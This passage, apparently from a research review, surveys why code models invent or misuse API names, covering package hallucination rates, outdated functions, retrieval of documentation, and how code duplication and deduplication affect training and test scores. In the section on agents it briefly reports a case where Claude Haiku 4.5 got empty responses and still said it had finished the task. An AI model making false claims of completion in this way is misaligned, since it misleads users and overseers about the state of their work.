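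Models don't seem to invent very common module names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from real chatbot conversations and found that none of the module names that appeared in hundreds of snippets were invented. Newer models mostly made one-off mistakes. However, the study counted how often names appear in the models' output, which doesn't directly measure how common they are in the training data.

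Error rates for packages also depend heavily on the checking method, so they are hard to compare across studies. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted correct import names as invented packages, and fixing this and other problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate for eight models was 24.7%, but counting modules that come with the programming language as inventions would have raised it to 32.3%.

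*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,794 tasks in Rust, a less widely used language. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and they invented packages at similar rates whatever their size. This suggests that a shortage of examples was not the main cause, since larger models should then have done better, as they did on CloudAPIBench. Zheng and colleagues instead found recurring confusions. For example, the syntax for external packages and internal modules is much the same in Rust, which can lead a model to treat part of the standard library as a separate package.

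### Functions that are frequent but out of date

A function can be common in training data and still be the wrong choice. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, once solved least-squares problems with `torch.gels`. Its developers replaced it with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Old programs stay online, so training data continues to include the old names long after the developers have advised against them.

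In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of outdated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 pieces of public code that used an outdated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut off each piece just before the function call and had seven models complete the next line.

The code before the gap largely determined which function the models chose. Among completions that used either function, the models chose the outdated one 70% to 90% of the time when the original code used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when the original code used the replacement. The overall figure of 25% to 38% is less informative because about a third of the prompts came from outdated code. Most completions used neither function, so all these percentages describe a minority of the output.

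If frequency alone decided which function a model chose, libraries with a larger share of outdated code should have produced more outdated completions. Wang and colleagues' counts do not show this:

| Library | Outdated share of the code found | Outdated share of completions |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 45% | Under 20% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| NumPy | 16% | Under 20% |
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |

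The researchers suggest context as the explanation instead. PyTorch's developers moved many functions without changing how they work, so the surrounding code looks the same before and after the change and gives a model few clues about which name to use. The counts come from a code search rather than the models' training data, so frequency may matter more than the table suggests.

Outdated names still cause errors in newer models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, for a program that uses LangChain, a fast-changing library for building applications with language models. Three of the import lines did not work with the current version. One tried to load `PyPDFLoader` from its old location, `langchain.document_loaders`, but the developers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

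In a sample of 100 programs written by models from Mistral and DeepSeek, 84 had at least one problem with imports. Of the 228 problems found, 93 involved wrong locations and only 28 involved invented names. The 84% is a high estimate of failure because the count also included unnecessary imports.

### When documentation helps and when it hurts

The usual remedy is to let the model read the documentation. Jain and colleagues had each model draft a call, used the draft to search for a matching function, placed what they found above the task and asked the model to try again. They deliberately used a search that found the right function only half the time. For GPT-4o the results were:

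| GPT-4o's valid calls | Frequent functions | Middling functions | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Documentation every time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

Documentation improved performance on rare functions but seriously reduced it on frequent ones. When the search returned the wrong function, GPT-4o apparently often followed it rather than what it had learned in training, probably because the prompt told it to use the information as a reference. Mallen and colleagues had found a milder effect with trivia, where retrieval sometimes lowered accuracy on popular subjects. A more accurate search would reduce the harm, but StarCoder2-3B needed one that was right more than 80% of the time to perform as well on frequent functions as it did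 without documentation.

The selective method in the last row retrieves documentation only when the drafted function does not exist or the model gave any part of its name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, it searched for only 3% of the frequent functions and 51% of the rare ones. This avoided the loss on frequent functions entirely and beat constant retrieval on rare ones, presumably because it left more of the model's correct drafts alone. DeepSeekCoder-33B recovered most of its loss on frequent functions, rising from 69.27% to 86.83%, compared with 90.24% without documentation. The team chose the threshold using some of the same tasks, so the method might work slightly less well on others.

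Made-up API names are easier to detect than wrong answers to trivia questions. A program can check whether `get_latest_upgrade_details` exists before anyone runs the code, but it can detect that Oslo is the wrong birthplace for Tollan only if it has a source that contains the right one.

Code models sometimes use outdated functions even when given correct documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 library changes released after December 2023. With a short description of the change, about 75% of the programs adopted it at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Some of the failing programs still used the old function. Asking the models to check their own work raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. Most of the models were small or old, so current ones may follow documentation better.

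Model size affects how much retrieval helps. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of writing code for a specified library version, found that retrieval helped GPT-4.1 with seven of the ten most common libraries, the mini version with five and the smallest version with three. Extra context can also change the type of error. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), which had models write tests for existing software, invented packages fell from 23.2% to 3.9% of API errors in Go code when context was added, while invented functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. These are shares of the errors, so the number of invented functions may not have risen.

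### Agents that can look things up

Many developers now use coding agents, which can search, read files and run the code they write. Running the code immediately exposes most invented functions. Majdoub and colleagues combined documentation with automatic checks of the result and cut library errors by 38% to 55% in five models, including GPT-5.

Documentation still helps agents most with unfamiliar interfaces. In one example from *Agent-Diff* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to use Hubs, a feature of the file-sharing service Box. With the relevant documentation, it used the right functions and succeeded. Without it, the model tried an existing feature called Collections, got empty responses and reported that it had finished the task. So an agent may make false statements about a result even when it can run code.

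Agents may not check API references even when they can. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that only 1.3% of agents' interactions with documentation involved API references. They used instruction files written for agents far more often.

*YUL* (2026) shows that how often coding agents use outdated components depends heavily on the tool. Two agents had to add outside components to software projects. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks, both wrote an old version number from memory in all 30 of their runs, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. They rarely used old versions of Python or JavaScript packages, because they added those with commands that fetch the latest release. The old versions are real and the program may run well with them, so a test run gives the agent no reason to check the version number.

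## How does duplicated code affect the errors of code models?

Programmers copy code more than websites copy news articles. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) examined 428 million files from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found only 85 million distinct ones. The abstract gives the share of clones as 70%, although those two counts imply about 80%. The study excluded forks, which are copies of whole projects that users can make with one click. In the text collections that Lee and colleagues studied, at most 14% of documents were near-duplicates, though some of those collections had already been filtered.

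### Bundled libraries

Much of the copying comes from libraries that developers store inside their own projects. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023) reports that 40% of Java files and 94% of JavaScript files on GitHub were copies of others. Máj attributes the JavaScript figure to `node_modules`, the folder where npm puts the libraries a project needs. According to *DéjàVu*, a study Máj worked on, the 6% of JavaScript projects that included this folder accounted for almost 70% of the files.

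Bundling makes some function names look more familiar than they are. If 10,000 projects bundle a library, the raw data contains 10,000 definitions of each of its functions, even one that only ten programmers have ever called. Each of those ten calls shows the function in a different program, so the calls are like independent articles about Mira Tollan, while the bundled copies are like reprints of the notice about her.

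### Duplicates that raise test scores

Researchers usually test a model on files kept out of its training data. If some of those files have copies in the training data, the model can score well by memorising them. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured this effect. It examined ten public datasets whose makers had tried to remove exact copies, and found that near-duplicates still made up between 5% and 69% of each dataset.

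Allamanis then trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript files:

| Training data | Test files | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | Including copies of training files | 55.1% | 17.7% |
| With duplicates | New files only | 49.1% | 8.6% |
| Without duplicates | New files only | 49.2% | 8.3% |

Duplicated code doubled the model's apparent accuracy on names, such as those of functions and variables. Code models also invent names, so a test with many copies could badly understate how often a model gets names wrong in new code. The effect grew as Allamanis made the network larger.

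The last two rows, by contrast, show that the model did about equally well on new files whether or not it had trained on duplicates. Allamanis writes that duplicates in training almost always made models worse, but most of the differences were about a point or less. One program for guessing variable names did better with the duplicates (34.4% against 29.4%), perhaps because removing them left it with less data. These models were small by current standards. The test counted only whether a prediction was right, and a wrong prediction could be a real name in the wrong place.

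*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in pretrained models. Models pretrained on code that also appeared in later tests did better on that code than models pretrained without it, even after fine-tuning.

Developers can reduce the influence of duplicates without deleting them. Allamanis suggests giving each of a file's c copies a weight of 1/c in training, so that 500 copies together count as much as one file. The model would still train on the small differences between the copies.

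### Do code models improve without duplicates?

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report the largest published gain from removing duplicated code. They collected GitHub repositories (projects with their files and history) containing 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were distinct. Among the distinct files with permissive licences, 38.6% were near-duplicates that a MinHash filter could remove.

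The team trained one model with 350 million parameters on the Python files that included near-duplicates, and another on the Python files that remained after filtering. They tested both on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems:

| Problems solved | With near-duplicates | Without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, one attempt | 11.0% | 13.9% |
| HumanEval, at least once in 100 attempts | 27.2% | 37.0% |
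| MBPP, one attempt | 11.6% | 15.9% |
| MBPP, at least once in 100 attempts | 45.0% | 54.7% |

Both models processed about 236 billion tokens. Filtering reduced the Python files from 191 to 80 gigabytes, so the second model must have made roughly twice as many passes over its data. Apparently, repeating all files evenly did less harm than repeating some much more than others, which agrees with the experiments on text.

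Stricter filtering brought smaller gains. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) took data that had already gone through a near-duplicate filter, lowered the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.7, and compared runs of five tokens instead of single tokens. This removed another 16% to 20% of files. With 100 attempts per problem, models with 1.1 billion parameters then solved 1 to 3 percentage points more of the problems in HumanEval and 1 to 4 points more in MBPP.

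The same team also hid one line of a working program and checked whether the model reproduced it exactly. Stricter filtering raised accuracy from 42% to 45% in Python and from 64% to 66% in Java, but lowered it from 61% to 57% in JavaScript.

Developers also disagree about whether to remove duplicates by file or by repository. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes removing only whole repositories that closely resemble another, because deleting single files could break up a project. In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on 486 million Python files. Filtering by repository kept 99 billion tokens, over half of them in files identical to another file. Filtering by file kept 33 billion, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on those did clearly better on HumanEval and MBPP.

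HumanEval and MBPP may not reveal the harm from filtering by file, because each problem asks for one self-contained function. A model can do well on them without having seen how one file in a project calls functions defined in another. If a filter removes the file with the definitions and keeps the one with the calls, the model has less chance to learn how the two fit together, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

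These teams measured whether programs passed tests and did not count invented functions or packages. A program can fail because the model invented a function or because it got the arithmetic wrong. HumanEval scores are also a poor guide to how well a model knows obscure libraries, as Jain and colleagues' results showed. The gains from deduplication are therefore good evidence that it helps small models solve programming exercises, but not that it reduces API hallucinations.

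### Nineteen copies of the same project

Git, the system most projects use to track changes, also keeps every saved version of a file, so each edit leaves a near-copy. Older training sets included only the latest version of each file, but some newer ones include the history so that models can learn how programmers change code. A file edited 30 times may then appear 30 times in the training set.

Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, published in November, measured this repetition in 306 randomly chosen active repositories and 25 mature ones with long histories. Chopra then ran the deduplication script released by BigCode, the project behind The Stack, across all versions of each file:

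| Median | Typical repository | Mature repository |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, relative to the current code | 19 times | 89 times |
| After exact matching | 19 times | 89 times |
| After near-duplicate matching | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Files whose current version survives | 52% | 40% |
| The same, keeping the newest version | 94% | 94% |

(The near-duplicate figures for mature repositories come from ten of the 25.)

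Exact matching removes almost nothing because each edit makes the file slightly different. But the edits are small. Only 8.7% of a changed file's text is new in a typical repository, and 1.9% in a mature one. Near-duplicate matching therefore groups most versions of a file together and keeps one from each group. About two copies' worth of code remains because some edits are large enough to separate an old version from a newer one.

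The script keeps whichever version it reads first. Chopra sorted the versions by a hash of their contents, which is unrelated to their dates, so which version the script kept was effectively random. The 40% and 52% figures would change with a different order. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised both to 94%, and the remaining text grew only slightly, to 2.1 and 2.2 times the size of the current code.

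Chopra knows of no published training set whose makers ran such a filter across versions of the same file, so the measurements show what would happen if they did, not what current models have trained on. But training sets without version histories also contain old code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), which Chopra cites, reports that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 have a later version in the same repository. Roughly a sixth of those later versions fix bugs.

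Developers who compare files from different repositories use other rules to choose which copy to keep. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes preferring files from repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks, with the date as a tiebreaker. Huang and colleagues also use stars and dates. These rules could therefore keep an old copy of a library bundled in a popular project and remove a newer copy from a less popular one.

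Training on version histories brings back the testing problem that Allamanis described. SWE-bench tests models on real bugs that developers have already fixed, and Chopra found that each fix appeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Deleting only the version that first contained the fix leaves the later copies in the training data. Chopra did not measure whether these copies raise models' scores.

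Chopra trained no models and makes no claim about how near-copies affect training. Chopra argues that developers should keep the newest version because it matches current APIs, but labels this as argument rather than measurement.

### How an old copy could teach an outdated call

An invented example shows how the choice of version might matter. Suppose a mapping library had a function called `find_path`, which its developers removed and replaced with `find_route`. A thousand projects each have a file that uses the library, and each file has 20 versions. The first 14 versions call `find_path` and the last six call `find_route`. The edits are small enough for a filter to put all 20 versions in one group:

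| Versions kept for training | Files calling `find_path` | Files calling `find_route` |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| One arbitrary version per project | About 700 | About 300 |
| The newest version per project | 0 | 1,000 |

Keeping an arbitrary version removes 95% of the text, but 70% of the remaining files still contain `find_path`, the function that was removed from the library. In both of the first two sets, `find_path` appears more than twice as often as its replacement, so a model trained on either set might suggest it to a programmer whose version of the library no longer has it. Keeping the newest version is the only option that changes the proportion of files containing each function.

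This is an inference from how the filter works, because nobody has trained models on data prepared in these three ways and counted their outdated calls. The effect might be small, since Wang and colleagues found that the surrounding code strongly influences whether a model writes an outdated function or its replacement. A model might therefore still write `find_route` in a program that otherwise looks modern. Real data would also be less tidy, since the newest version of an abandoned project may still call `find_path`.

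Keeping only the newest version also has a drawback. Some programmers must use an old version of a library, where `find_path` is correct, and a model never trained on that name could not help them. Training on the edits themselves might serve both groups, because an edit that replaces `find_path` with `find_route` shows which name came later. Chopra recommends keeping every version for that kind of training and concentrating on the changed lines, so that the model does not mostly learn to copy the rest.

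### Which findings from text should apply to code?

Frequency seems to affect code models too, since all 12 models in Jain and colleagues' study did much worse on rare functions. Deduplication probably also reduces verbatim copying of code. Lee and colleagues' explanation for this effect does not depend on the text being English, and Allamanis's larger networks gained more from duplicated test files, as one would expect if they had memorised more.

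Repeated training data could cause more errors in code than in prose. Hernandez and colleagues found that it particularly harmed models' ability to copy a name from earlier in the same text. Programs constantly reuse names defined a few lines earlier, and a single wrong letter can stop a program from running. A model with this weakness might get a function's name wrong even when the function's definition is in the prompt. No one appears to have tested this in code models.

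Memorising exact wording is less of a problem for code, however, because a function's name has only one valid spelling, whereas a writer can state Tollan's birthplace in many ways. Thousands of Python programs contain the line `import numpy as np`, and a model that recites it is usually following correct practice. Filters that compare whole files keep such lines when the rest of each file differs. A filter that removed every repeated line would delete many examples of correct usage, much as the most aggressive filter in the Tencent experiment gave the worst results on factual questions.

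Code also goes out of date, unlike a birthplace. Every copy of the notice about Tollan contains the same fact, so a filter can keep any of them without changing the fact. But versions of a program can use different names for the same function, so the version the filter keeps can determine which name the model learns.

Finally, compilers and tests catch some invented functions before they do harm, but they do not make a model less likely to invent one.

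### The experiment that nobody has published

To find out whether duplicates cause API hallucinations, researchers could train the same code model on differently filtered versions of one collection and test its calls to real libraries. They would need at least four training sets:

- the collection with only exact copies removed
- the collection with near-duplicates removed and an arbitrary copy kept
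- the collection with near-duplicates removed and the newest copy kept
- a random sample of the first set, as large as the filtered ones

The random sample would help separate the effect of removing copies from the effect of having less text. Every model should process the same number of tokens.

The researchers could then use tasks like those in CloudAPIBench and report the share of valid calls for functions of high, medium and low frequency. They should also record whether each invalid call used an invented name, an outdated name or the wrong arguments, since the choice of copy would mainly affect outdated names. They could use a separate set of prompts to measure how often each model recommends nonexistent packages.

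Sorting functions by frequency would need care, because deduplication changes the counts. Suppose one function appears in a single file with 500 copies, and another appears in ten unrelated programs:

| | Occurrences before deduplication | Occurrences after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Function in one copied file | 500 | 1 |
| Function in ten unrelated programs | 10 | 10 |

The copied function is frequent before deduplication and rare afterwards by Jain and colleagues' thresholds. The researchers would have to sort functions by their counts both before and after deduplication. If copies teach a model as much as independent uses do, deduplication should make the model much worse at calling the copied function. If copies teach it little, that function should be hard for it to call with or without deduplication. In both cases, the model should get better at calling the function that appears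 in ten programs, because it would spend less of its training on copies and see those ten programs more often.

The models would also have to be large enough to use some rare functions correctly. The deduplication experiments described above used models with 0.35 to 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a model of similar size, failed on nearly all the rare functions in CloudAPIBench. At that size, any effect would be easier to see in moderately common functions.

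The test would also need many tasks. CloudAPIBench has about 267 tasks on rare functions. If two models each got around a third of them right, a gap of up to about eight percentage points could be due to chance, so the researchers would need more tasks or several training runs for each dataset to detect a smaller effect.
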